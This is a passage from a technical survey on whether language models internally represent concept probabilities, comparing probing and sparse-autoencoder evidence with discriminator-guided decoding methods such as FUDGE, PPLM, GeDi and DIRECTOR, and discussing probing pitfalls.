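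Recovering a single concept therefore means undoing the mixture. If there are more concepts than coordinates, infinitely many solutions fit equally well, and choosing one requires a further assumption. Liu and colleagues assume that only a few concepts are present in any context. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether A has the properties needed for this assumption to give a unique answer.

The theorem also applies only to the final hidden state of an ideal predictor, whereas Suau and colleagues looked for expert units in every block of the model. The only step after the final hidden state is comparing it with the output vectors, so the theorem can't show where or how the model detected a concept.

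The formula does offer a simple account of steering. Liu and colleagues explain in the 2025 paper that if two contexts differ only in one concept, the difference between their hidden states lies along that concept's direction. Adding a multiple of this difference to another hidden state is then equivalent to changing the concept's log-probabilities. For a binary concept, this adds a fixed amount to the log odds, as in the account of Bigelow and colleagues.

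### Looking for log-probabilities in trained models

In their 2025 paper, Liu and colleagues tested their theory on the same 27 concepts. For each concept, they computed the average difference between the two words in its pairs and trained a linear classifier to tell them apart. They then compared every difference vector with every classifier. In LLaMA-2 and Pythia, each classifier lined up well with the difference vector for its own concept and poorly with the others, as the theory predicts.

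This is a weak test. Each classifier learned from the same words used to compute its matching difference vector, so the two would tend to agree anyway. Vectors for unrelated concepts also tend to be nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. Any model with a consistent direction for each concept would pass, whether or not the positions along those directions were log-probabilities.

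The 2026 paper introduces ConCA, a method designed to extract the log-probabilities without labels. ConCA is a variant of the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden states from a large set of features, with only a few active at a time. In an ordinary sparse autoencoder, an inactive feature is near zero. In ConCA, a feature is supposed to be log p(z|x), so zero would mean that the concept is certainly present. ConCA therefore passes the features through a roughly exponential function, which turns log-probabilities back into something like probabilities, and applies its sparsity penalty to the result.

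Liu and colleagues trained ConCA and three kinds of sparse autoencoder, each with 32,768 features, on hidden states from 200 million tokens. For each of the 27 concepts, they trained a supervised classifier and found the feature that best matched its output. The table gives the average correlation for ConCA with layer normalisation and for the best sparse autoencoder, along with the error in rebuilding the hidden states.

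| Model | Correlation, ConCA | Correlation, best autoencoder | Error, ConCA | Error, same autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 | 0.65 | 7.6 | 7.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.81 | 0.76 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.77 | 0.68 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.79 | 0.73 | 6.0 | 3.1 |

ConCA's features matched the classifiers better than the autoencoder's did in all five models, although the autoencoder rebuilt the hidden states more accurately on Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3. The correlations are less impressive than they look because many of the concepts have only 50 word pairs. By a rough calculation, the best of 32,768 unrelated features would reach a correlation of about 0.4 on 100 words by chance. Chance helps both methods, so it doesn't explain ConCA's lead, but it means correlations for these concepts should be compared with about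 0.4 rather than zero.

The larger problem is that a feature could correlate strongly with the classifier's output without representing probabilities. The words for each concept fall into two groups, such as verbs with and without an ending, so a feature that merely switched between two values would produce a high correlation. The result is therefore good evidence that a feature can detect the concept, but not that it estimates p(z|x).

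ConCA's advantage was also less clear on practical tasks. Liu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the extracted features for 113 classification datasets, using 4 to 128 labelled examples. ConCA often had a higher AUROC than the autoencoders, but the differences were not statistically significant. It did better in nearly all settings on eight further datasets that tested the classifiers on altered text, such as translations or sentences with changed names.

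They also ran a simulation with five binary concepts and a hidden state of ten dimensions, enough for the two values of each concept but not for all 32 combinations. A linear probe classified the concepts with 92.3% accuracy. ConCA's features correlated with the probe's outputs at 0.81, compared with 0.64 for a sparse autoencoder's. Because they knew how the data was generated, they could have calculated the true probability of each concept, but they again compared the features with a probe's outputs.

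### Processes with a known posterior

Research on belief states makes the comparison with the true probabilities. It uses hidden Markov processes, the kind of artificial process Shai and colleagues trained their transformers on. The belief state is the correct distribution over the hidden states given the tokens so far, and it corresponds to p(z|x).

One such process, Mess3, has three hidden states. Each belief state consists of three probabilities that sum to one, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Together, the points form a fractal. The linear map that Shai and colleagues fitted to the activations reproduced this fractal closely, and the match was better when the model's prediction error was lower. Many of the points represent real uncertainty between the hidden states, so the experiment provides evidence about graded probabilities, which the log-posterior theorem doesn't cover.

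This map recovers probabilities rather than their logs. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), a study of transformers trained on games of chance, explains why one might expect this. The probability of any future event is a weighted sum of the probabilities in the belief state, so a model that stores those probabilities can make any prediction with a linear map. In the log-posterior theorem, however, hidden states are linear in log-probabilities. The two results can't both be exact over the full range, because 0.01 and 0.0001 are almost the same as probabilities but far apart as logs. They might apply to different layers, since only the final hidden state has to supply logs to the output step.

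Mess3 is also an unlucky choice of process. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* points out that a fixed linear map converts its belief states into next-token probabilities and back. If a linear probe can recover one, it can recover the other, so probing can't establish whether the transformer represents the hidden states or only its own next prediction. This is another form of the trivial case in which z is the next word itself.

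To separate the two, the same study used 40 hidden Markov processes and existing language models, with no further training. The models read long sequences from each process, and the experimenters fitted probes to the activations after at least 15,000 tokens. They compared how well the probes recovered the belief states with how well next-token probabilities alone would account for them. Where belief states should in theory contain information beyond the next-token probabilities, the activations also contained extra information, and the two amounts were correlated across the 40 processes. For Mess3, the activations contained no extra information, as expected.

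This is the best evidence in this section that learning to predict can produce more than next-token probabilities. But the setting is very different from ordinary text, where no one knows the true hidden states or the rules that govern them.

Jerpelea's planted variable is closer to ordinary text. In a control model from that experiment, a linear map recovered the ideal probabilities poorly but still picked the active value more often than chance, which shows how easily detection can be mistaken for a belief. Long stretches with the same hidden value don't help distinguish the two, because the ideal observer becomes almost certain and any reasonable detector will give the same answer. A test of graded probabilities therefore has to use moments when the evidence is mixed.

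### Hidden concepts in a prompt

In artificial processes, the experimenter defines the hidden variable explicitly. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) examines concepts that a model must infer from a few examples in its prompt. One task uses pairs of numbers such as "5, 9. 3, 7. 1, 5. 2," where the hidden rule is to add 4 and the answer is 6. The experimenters trained a two-layer transformer on several such rules and averaged the output of its second attention layer for each rule. The averages lay close to a straight line, in order of the number added, and the line accounted for over 99.9% of the variance.

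When the experimenters set the activations to points between the two ends of the line, the transformer added the corresponding intermediate number. The line therefore affects the output, but it represents the size of the number, not a probability. If the midpoint meant that the rules at the two ends were equally likely, the transformer should have split its predictions between two answers. One example is enough to identify the rule in this task, so the transformer has little uncertainty to represent.

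The other task used Gemma-2-27B, a much larger pretrained model from Google. In the prompt "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," the answer is Ottawa, and the hidden concept is the country that links each city to its capital. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. The experimenters took two prompts about different countries and copied the output of two attention heads from one prompt to the other. The source prompt could pair universities with telephone codes while the receiving prompt paired cities with capitals. In that case, the model should have moved towards the source country's capital if the heads carried the country, and towards a telephone code if they carried only an answer.

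With 20 examples in the prompt, the capital of the copied country rose from a typical rank in the hundreds or thousands to the top ten at least 73% of the time, and became the most likely answer more than 40% of the time. The model therefore represents the country separately from the answer and uses that representation, which is spread over the output of two attention heads rather than held in a single unit.

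With only two examples, the activations for different countries were already partly distinct, so the country was partly readable, but copying the activations had much less effect on the answer. In about 30% of cases, the capital still ranked around 1,000th or lower.

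## The case for a separate discriminator

A language model may learn to track topics and languages by predicting the next word, but it won't necessarily learn to track the property a user has in mind, such as iambic pentameter or a company's own definition of a safe reply. Engineers can instead collect texts, label them for that property and train a separate discriminator, p(c|x), on the labeled texts.

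The couplet experiment, in which classifiers on GPT-2 Medium's last layer failed at metre and rhyme, makes the best case for doing so. Yang and Klein drew ten million texts from the same model, cut off their endings, and trained three small recurrent networks to predict from the remainder whether the full text would scan, rhyme and end a sentence. The training texts contained almost no correct couplets. Even so, GPT-2 Medium completed 44% of the couplets correctly when these networks guided it, compared with none on its own and 21% after fine-tuning on similar data. (Shakespeare's own lines scored 45%, because the program that checked them missed older pronunciations and loose rhymes.)

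Labels also specify what the classifier should detect. A program defined what counted as metre and rhyme, whereas the expert units for "woman" brought lovers and childbearing into a sentence about a warrior. Labelled data can contain unwanted associations too, and a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews may learn associations specific to films. But engineers can test a separate classifier on new texts before using it to guide a language model, and replace it if it fails.

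A separate classifier can also work without the model's hidden states. Yang and Klein's method, FUDGE, needs only the model's next-token probabilities, so the same predictor can guide any model that splits text into the same tokens. To impose several attributes at once, FUDGE adds the log-probabilities from each attribute's predictor, assuming that the attributes are independent given the text.

Yang and Klein used this freedom in FUDGE to make translations from Spanish more formal. They trained a formality predictor on English sentences alone and attached it to an existing translation model. The average probability of formality, estimated by another classifier, rose only from 0.45 to 0.51, but BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, also rose, from 17.0 to 18.0. A second model that rewrote the translations in a formal style scored 0.96 on formality, but BLEU fell to 7.9 because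 the rewriting lost much of the meaning.

### Changing the stored activations

PPLM, the method of Dathathri and colleagues, uses a classifier to change the hidden computation. In each layer, a transformer stores two vectors for every earlier token, a key and a value, and later tokens get their information about the past from this store. Call the store H. Before each new token, PPLM does the following:

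1. It runs the language model and lets a classifier estimate log p(c|x).
2. It calculates the gradient g, the direction in which changing H would raise this estimate fastest.
3. It takes a step in that direction, ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ, where α sets the size of the step and γ sets how far to correct for the length of g.
4. After 3 to 10 such steps, it recomputes the next-token probabilities from H + ΔH and samples a token.

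To keep the text fluent, PPLM penalises changes that move the next-token distribution far from the original one. It also samples from a weighted geometric mean of the altered and original distributions, with a weight of 0.8 to 0.95 on the altered one.

The classifier in PPLM is hardly external, because it is a single linear layer applied to GPT-2's own output hidden states, averaged over the text. It has about 1,000 parameters per attribute. Another version requires no training. The user supplies a list of words on a topic, and the "classifier" is the total probability that GPT-2 gives to those words as the next token.

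Human judges found 46.9% of the word-list version's texts on topic, compared with 11.1% for unmodified GPT-2 and 15.8% when Dathathri and colleagues picked the best of several unmodified samples. For sentiment, picking the best sample did slightly better than changing the activations, at 41.5% against 39.6%, and changing the activations reduced the fluency rating from 3.54 to 2.79 out of 5. Combining the two methods raised the sentiment figure to 73.7%. Picking the best sample helped more with sentiment than with topic because unmodified GPT-2 often writes both positive and negative sentences but seldom writes about a given topic.

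In the topic experiment, PPLM also raised the probability of related words that were not on the list, which favours the internal view. In a sample on science, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before "laws", the first word from the list. Pushing the hidden states towards a few words therefore seems to move them towards a topic. When Dathathri and colleagues instead raised the listed words' probabilities directly at the output, judges found 35.7% of the texts on topic, compared with 47.8% for PPLM with ranking.

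### Reweighting every candidate word

FUDGE applies the product formula to each candidate token without changing the hidden states. Because its predictor estimates whether the finished text will have the attribute, FUDGE can favour a word that prepares for a later one. In one couplet, the second line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables, the guided model wrote "pretty" before "clear", which put the rhyme on the tenth syllable instead of the eighth.

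On the topics used for PPLM, judges found 74% of FUDGE's texts relevant, compared with 45% of PPLM's. FUDGE took 15 minutes to generate 420 texts, while PPLM took a few hours. However, FUDGE's predictor has to assess every candidate token separately, so FUDGE considers only 200 candidates at each step.

Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, avoid this cost by using a small language model as the classifier. They train it on labelled texts, each starting with a code for its class, so that it learns p(x|c) for the desired class c and p(x|c̄) for the opposite class c̄. Bayes' rule turns these into a classification:

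p(c|x) = P(c) p(x|c)^(α/t) / [P(c) p(x|c)^(α/t) + P(c̄) p(x|c̄)^(α/t)]

Here t is the number of tokens and α is a learned scale. With an exponent of 1, this would be the exact posterior under the small model. Krause and colleagues divide by t because doing so made generation more robust across text lengths.

A language model scores every possible next token at once, so running it once for each of two classes is enough to classify the text as continued by each candidate token. An ordinary classifier would need a separate run for each candidate, or more than 20,000 runs for a typical vocabulary. In tests, a GeDi model with 345 million parameters guided a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion. Generation took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 without guidance and 3.116 with PPLM.

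The division also cancels some of the features that the training data for both classes share. Suppose a small model trained on film reviews gives "delightful" a probability of 0.004 in positive reviews and 0.001 in negative ones, while "cinematic" has 0.010 in both. With even prior odds and an exponent of 1, "delightful" makes the positive class 80% likely, but "cinematic" leaves it at 50%, so guidance doesn't favour film vocabulary. Krause and colleagues found that the small model by itself tended to turn any prompt into a film review. When it guided the larger model, the sentiment carried over to passages from books, but most of the film vocabulary didn't.

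Like several later methods, GeDi raises the classifier's estimate to a power greater than 1. This strengthens the control, but the target is no longer p(x|c). With an exponent of 5, a word with an estimate of 0.9 has its probability multiplied by about 19 relative to a word with an estimate of 0.5. Under Bayes' rule, the factor would be 1.8. Yang and Klein don't use an exponent because they want to keep p(x|c) as the target.

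These designs date from 2019 and 2020, or early 2021 for FUDGE, and later work changed how the discriminator is used. *BetterV* (2024), which applies discriminator guidance to the hardware language Verilog, describes the DExperts method of 2021 as contrasting an expert model with an anti-expert during generation. *DisCup* (2022) instead uses the discriminator during training. The language model proposes likely next tokens, the discriminator weights them, and training adjusts a short sequence of artificial tokens. Placed at the start of the prompt, this sequence steers the unchanged model.

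Reward-guided decoding replaces p(c|x) with the more general factor exp(r(x)/β), where r(x) is a learned score for the text and β sets how strongly the score counts. The result is still a product of experts.

### A second head on the same model

Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, put the classifier inside the language model. Beside the usual output step, or head, DIRECTOR adds a second linear head, which estimates for each possible next token the probability that the text with that token belongs to the desired class. The model then samples from

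p(w) = p_LM(w) · p_class(c|w)^γ / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one and γ sets the strength of control. Both heads read the same hidden state, so scoring the whole vocabulary costs little more than normal generation. Training alternates between ordinary text for the first head and labelled text for the second, and it adjusts the layers they share.

Arora and colleagues tested this on a dialogue model with 400 million parameters. An evaluation classifier judged 60.7% of the original model's replies to toxic messages safe, compared with 90.3% of DIRECTOR's. When people compared 150 replies from each model, they judged 107 of DIRECTOR's safe and 54 of the original's. FUDGE reached only 62.8% on the automatic test and took almost nine times as long as the original model. However, this version of FUDGE reweighted only the 10 most probable tokens, whereas Yang and Klein's reweighted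 200.

To see how much depended on retraining the shared layers, Arora and colleagues froze them and trained only the new head:

| Task and measure | Original model | Only the new head trained | Whole model trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies | 60.7% | 77.5% | 90.3% |
| Replies without contradictions | 77.0% | 91.4% | 92.1% |
| Repetition score (lower is better) | 74.8 | 34.3 | 22.9 |

The paper concludes that the frozen version "does not work well". That is fair for someone who wants the safest replies, but the results are still encouraging for classifiers inside the model. A linear head on unchanged hidden states achieved more than half of the improvement in safety and about 95% of the improvement in avoiding contradictions.

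The safety result may not show that the hidden states contain information about whether a reply is safe. The new head has a separate set of weights for every token in the vocabulary, so it could learn which words are usually offensive and penalise them in any context. A fixed list of bad words would do the same without using the hidden state. Contradiction is harder to reduce to a list, since the same reply can contradict one conversation and fit another. The contradiction result is therefore better evidence that the hidden states already contained the relevant information, unless the head mostly learned to favour bland replies.

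*Bridging the Gap Between Training and Inference of Bayesian Controllable Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) also uses frozen hidden states. Its Gemini Discriminator (unrelated to Google's later models) has two networks. The first, a small one, classifies the text from GPT-2 Large's hidden state after each token. Running GPT-2 again for every candidate next token would be slow, so the second network estimates the same score from the previous hidden state and the candidate's embedding, a fixed vector for that token. The second network is trained to imitate the first, a technique called distillation, and it alone guides GPT-2's choice of tokens.

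### How external an external discriminator is

The methods form a scale, which runs from a network that never sees the language model's hidden states to one with no trained parameters:

| Method | What the classifier reads | What training changes |
|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | The text | A separate network |
| GeDi | The text | A separate language model |
| Gemini Discriminator | Frozen hidden states and the candidate's embedding | Two small networks |
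| DIRECTOR, whole model | Shared hidden states | The language model and a linear head |
| DIRECTOR, frozen | Frozen hidden states | A linear head |
| PPLM with a classifier | Frozen hidden states, averaged over the text | About 1,000 parameters per attribute |
| PPLM with a word list | The model's own next-token probabilities | Nothing |

The order is approximate, because DIRECTOR adds only one layer but can alter the whole model. Self-conditioning would come at the bottom of the table because it requires no training, although it needs labelled sentences to choose its units.

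Only the top two rows are pure tests of the external view. When a small classifier on frozen hidden states guides writing well, the language model has already computed most of what the classifier needs to detect the concept. PPLM's sentiment classifier was trained on film reviews, yet it could steer continuations of "The potato". GPT-2's hidden states must therefore contain information about sentiment that is not specific to films, whether or not GPT-2 uses it without steering.

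Methods further down the table also lose some of the practical advantages of a separate discriminator. A head fitted to one model's hidden states doesn't work with another model, and engineers can't attach it to a service that returns only probabilities. DIRECTOR's joint training also slightly raised the language model's perplexity in some of Arora and colleagues' experiments.

### Judging a text before it is finished

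A discriminator that guides writing has to judge incomplete texts, but most labels describe complete ones. Suppose that the text so far is "The film was" and half of the model's possible continuations are positive overall. After "The film was not", 40% are still positive, because some go on to say "not only moving but funny". The correct estimates are then 0.5 and 0.4, and guidance should make "not" slightly less likely. A classifier trained only on complete reviews might read "The film was not" as a complaint and return 0.1. If its other estimates are right, "not" gets a quarter of the weight it should have. (These numbers are also invented.)

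There is an exact condition behind this. If the estimates are correct, the estimate before a word equals the average of the estimates after it, weighted by the model's probability for each word:

p(c|s) = Σ p(w|s) p(c|s,w), summed over all words w

The table for "sparrow" satisfied this condition, since its product column summed to the starting probability of 0.2. A classifier of complete texts generally violates it. The intermediate terms then no longer cancel, so errors build up from word to word, and the finished texts don't follow p(x|c) even if the classifier is perfectly accurate on finished texts. A reward trained on complete answers causes the same problem in reward-guided decoding.

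PPLM is vulnerable to this mismatch because Dathathri and colleagues train its classifier on whole sentences but use it to choose the next token. FUDGE is designed to avoid it by training on every prefix. But the formula also contains p(w|s), so the correct estimate for a prefix depends on which model will finish the text. If "The film was not" is finished by a model that tends to write more negative continuations, the correct estimate drops below 0.4. Yang and Klein trained their couplet and topic predictors on text from the model the predictors would guide, which avoids this problem. The same predictors are easy to attach to a newer model, but their estimates are then only approximate.

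Liu, Wang and colleagues address a different mismatch, between the human text a discriminator usually learns from, such as film reviews, and the GPT-2 text it has to judge. They argue that using GPT-2's hidden states reduces this mismatch, because GPT-2 was trained on a much wider range of text than the labelled set. To test this, they compared their system, the Gemini Discriminator, with a small recurrent network that takes the text itself as input. The two classified film reviews about equally well, with accuracies of 89.2% and 88.4%. But 75.3% of the Gemini Discriminator's sentiment samples were both strongly on target and fluent, compared with 34.8% for the recurrent network.

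The paper's ablation suggests another explanation. Without distillation, the discriminator still read GPT-2's hidden states and classified reviews even better, at 92.8%, yet only 31.5% of its samples met the standard, slightly worse than the recurrent network. On sentiment, then, the hidden states alone didn't produce the gain. Distillation seems to have helped by making the scores less extreme. After "The food is awful but the service is nice", the recurrent network gave a probability of 0.002 that the text was positive, the undistilled discriminator gave 0.000, and the distilled one gave 0.581. The method raises these scores to the fifth power, which makes extreme scores more damaging. However, these scores are for a single sentence, and no experiment varied only how extreme the scores were.

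The mismatch between the text a discriminator is trained on and the text it has to judge is still a concern. *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation* (2023) points out that users' prompts determine what a discriminator will have to judge, and no one can collect labelled examples for every prompt in advance. A good score on held-out examples from the training set is therefore poor evidence of how the discriminator will do on text unlike them. This weakens one of the main arguments for separate discriminators, which is that engineers can test them before using them.

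### Searching for whatever satisfies the classifier

The mismatch becomes much worse when a method actively searches for inputs with a high score. Bing and Shao (2026), in *The Illusion of Control*, studied this in concept-bottleneck models, which pass information about the desired attributes through a short code. Their code has 32 numbers for each attribute. An encoder computes the code from a text, linear classifiers predict the attributes from the code, and a third component uses the code to change the hidden states in every layer of the language model.

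During training, the code always comes from a real text, but generating a new text requires producing a code from the desired labels alone. The obvious way is to search for a code that the classifiers assign to those labels, which Bing and Shao call classifier inversion. They used 50 steps of gradient-based optimisation for each attribute.

The search met its own objective, but the texts it produced did not have the intended attributes. Bing and Shao tested four models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters on restaurant reviews labelled for sentiment, the writer's gender, cuisine and tense. Guessing would get 42.5% of the labels right on average, because cuisine has five options and the others have two. The four models scored between 41.5% and 46.9%. One text from the smallest model consisted of repeated words such as "class", "kids" and "special".

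The optimisation went wrong by producing codes unlike those in the training data. Bing and Shao measured how far each code lay from the average training code, relative to the normal spread. Real reviews' codes scored about 1.0, and optimised codes scored 3.3 to 3.7. In a Llama model with one billion parameters, the optimised codes changed the hidden states about 40 times as much as a real review's code did, and the changes grew from layer to layer.

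Two interventions make a convincing case that distance from the training codes causes the failure. Penalizing this distance during the search raised accuracy from 43.0% to 57.5% in the smallest model and from 41.5% to 52.9% in the Llama model. A second penalty applied only outside the normal range, so it could not work by pulling every code to the average, and it still raised accuracy by about nine points.

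But the penalised searches still did worse than a method with no search. Bing and Shao trained a small network to predict the average code of real reviews with a given combination of labels. On the same test, it reached 67.7% in the smallest model and 81.7% in the Llama model. They think the average works better than any one review's code because it drops that review's peculiarities. Averaging the codes of 256 real reviews did almost exactly as well as the trained network.

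"Collapse to chance" is too strong for some of Bing and Shao's results. On a test where half of the label combinations were new, inversion scored between 48.5% and 52.8% in three models, which is 6 to 10 points above guessing. In a separate check on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with sentiment as the only attribute, one evaluator put inversion at 50%, but another put it at 91.6%. Bing and Shao attribute the second score to an evaluator that calls broken text positive by default. But that doesn't explain why the same evaluator labelled 83% of the texts meant to be negative as negative. The texts were certainly broken, with a perplexity of 432 compared with 17 for those based on real reviews, but they may still have contained enough positive or negative words to count as controlled.

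Bing and Shao limit their claim to concept-bottleneck models, and the other designs have some protection. PPLM also follows a classifier's gradient, but it penalises departures from the original model's predictions at every step. FUDGE chooses only among words to which the model already assigns a high probability, and it doesn't search for hidden states.

That protection keeps the text readable but doesn't guarantee control. On the same restaurant reviews, Bing and Shao quote scores from the benchmark's creators of 42.5% for PPLM and 41.7% for FUDGE, no better than guessing, while the best method on the same GPT-2 Medium reached 68.7%. PPLM scored 50.0% on sentiment, which it had controlled well in its original experiments. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the discriminators failed on this data, the guidance was too weak, or four attributes at once were too many.

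## The case that readable information may go unused

Much of the evidence for the internal view consists of units that detect concepts well. Sceptics argue that good detection doesn't show that the model uses the information. A probe with a high score may have learned the concept from its own training data, and even when the hidden state contains the information, later layers may not use it.

A network could plausibly carry information that it doesn't use. Hidden states preserve much about the words of a text, and many of the text's other properties can be worked out from those words. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation loses nothing about its input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it.

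### What a probe can learn by itself

Hewitt and Liang measured this effect on ELMo, a 2018 language model. Their main task was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe reads a word's hidden state and assigns one of 45 tags, such as singular noun. For comparison, they built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. Grammar doesn't predict these tags, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

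| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes scored about the same on the real tags. But the larger network did almost as well on random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about ELMo. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the larger network did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

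Accuracy can also mislead in comparisons between layers. The linear probe's accuracy fell from 97.2% on ELMo's first layer to 96.6% on its second, but selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can memorise more easily from the first layer because it is easier to tell there which word the model is reading.

A high score on a control task may partly reflect the representation and not just the probe, because the task's random tags depend only on the identity of the word, which the hidden state usually contains. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on random tags, although the paper's other tests had suggested that this probe learned little by itself.

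Belinkov (2021) observes in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, that control tasks are also harder to design for a property of a whole sentence, such as "about birds". Control tasks can still work when the experimenter knows which shortcut to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning will recover an answer when patched into a model. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To rule this out, the experimenters trained control probes on labels shuffled among the states at each position. The real probes' AUROC exceeded that of the controls by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

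*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. High selectivity doesn't show, however, that the model uses the property.

### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly by removing a property from the hidden states of BERT, a model that predicts words from the text on both sides. Their procedure has four steps:

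1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the hidden states that feed BERT's word-prediction layer.
2. Project the hidden states so that the directions the classifier used disappear.
3. Repeat with new classifiers until one does no more than a point better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Let BERT predict words from what is left.

Deleting any directions could make BERT less accurate, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

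| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech (45 classes) | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Type of name, if any | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

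BERT clearly relies on parts of speech. A probe can also read phrase boundaries well, but removing that information did not hurt BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues found essentially no correlation between how well a probe reads a property and how much removing it hurts performance, although with only six properties they could have missed a moderate correlation.

The phrase boundaries are a weaker example of unused information than the table suggests. In these tests BERT could see the word it had to predict, which is why it was right 94% of the time. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy started at 57.7%. It fell to 56.9% without phrase starts and to 56.2% without phrase ends, compared with 57.5% and 57.3% for the random deletions. BERT seems to use the boundaries a little when the word is hidden. Earlier layers may also have used them before they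 were removed, as Elazar and colleagues suggest. The procedure also removes only what a linear classifier can find.

Removing the sixth property, the grammatical relation between words, meant removing 738 of the 768 directions, and word prediction accuracy fell to 7.1%. Removing 738 random directions also lowered accuracy, to 12.3%, so most of the drop came from the number of directions removed rather than the loss of grammatical information.

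### Neurons that predict and neurons that matter

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, applied the same distinction to single neurons. They worked mainly with a multilingual version of BERT, which has 768 neurons in each layer's output, and with grammatical attributes such as tense and gender. For each attribute, they ranked the neurons in three ways:

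- by their weights in a linear probe
- by how much each neuron added to a classifier that assumes normally distributed values (the Gaussian ranking)
- by the difference between the neuron's mean values for the attribute's labels, with no probe at all

The first test measured how well a probe could predict the attribute from only the top neurons in each ranking. The Gaussian ranking was best for small groups of neurons, the linear ranking was best for large groups, and the mean-difference ranking was usually worst.

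They then shifted each of the top neurons towards its typical value for a different tense, number or gender, with larger steps for higher-ranked neurons, and looked at the words BERT predicted. The intervention succeeded if a prediction changed only in the intended respect, such as from "makes" to "made". For Spanish gender in layer 12, the mean-difference ranking succeeded in 35% of cases by changing 60 neurons, compared with 26% for the linear ranking with 130 neurons and 16% for the Gaussian ranking with 110. The mean-difference ranking also did best in most of the other comparisons, so the neurons most useful to a probe are not always the ones that most affect the model's output.

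The second test somewhat favours the mean-difference ranking, because the intervention moves each neuron by a multiple of its own mean difference, so the ranking that puts the largest differences first makes the largest changes. This ranking also caused more unintended errors, and Antverg and Belinkov acknowledge that it tends to select neurons that BERT also uses for other attributes. They conclude only that the information a layer encodes overlaps with, but is not identical to, the information the model uses.

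This matters for expert units because average precision doesn't measure the size of a response. A unit could have a value of 3.00 in every bird sentence and 2.99 in every other sentence. Its average precision would be a perfect 1, yet the difference may be too small to affect any later layer.

### How far luck reaches among 414,720 units

Suau and colleagues don't train a probe, so their units can't memorise labels as Hewitt and Liang's probes did. Belinkov recommends such parameter-free methods for this reason. But choosing the best of 414,720 units is also a kind of fitting.

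We can extend the earlier estimate, that luck alone could reach about 0.7 on the smallest sets, to larger ones. Suppose that every unit's scores are random and independent of the labels. With n₊ positive and n₋ negative sentences, a unit's AUROC then averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of

σ = √[(n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 · n₊ · n₋)]

The best of 414,720 independent draws from a normal distribution lies about 4.6 standard deviations above the mean. This gives the following results:

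| Positive sentences | Negative sentences | σ | Best AUROC expected by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.041 | 0.69 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.56 |

An AUROC of 0.95 on the smallest sets would be 11 standard deviations above chance. Even if we searched all 414,720 units on all 1,641 concepts (more than 680 million combinations), the best score expected by chance would be only about 0.75. Real units also share inputs and respond alike, so searching them is like searching a smaller number of independent units, and the best chance score should be lower than the table suggests.

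Average precision behaves much like AUROC when the two sets are equal in size, so luck doesn't explain the scores above 0.95. Choosing each unit on half of the sentences and scoring it on the other half would show whether luck explains the scores for the doubtful homographs.

### The keyword in the positive sentences

The calculation treats a unit's scores as random numbers, but units respond to words. As in the "note" example, a unit that responded only to the keyword "bird" would score perfectly on the sense concept.

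A unit could respond strongly to "bird" without any training. Suppose each unit has a fixed random value for each word, and max-pooling sets its score for a sentence to the highest value among the words. If "bird" has a higher value than 99.8% of the words in ordinary text, a 25-word sentence without it contains a higher-valued word only about 5% of the time, so the unit's AUROC for detecting "bird" is at least 0.95. Roughly one unit in 500 would meet this condition, or about 800 of 414,720.

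Trained models don't behave like this sketch, since a typical sense concept in RoBERTa Large had only a handful of units that good. But the sketch shows that random numbers are too easy a baseline. An untrained network would be a better one, and Belinkov cites several studies in which probes recovered significant information from randomised models. Suau and colleagues surveyed ten models, all of them trained.

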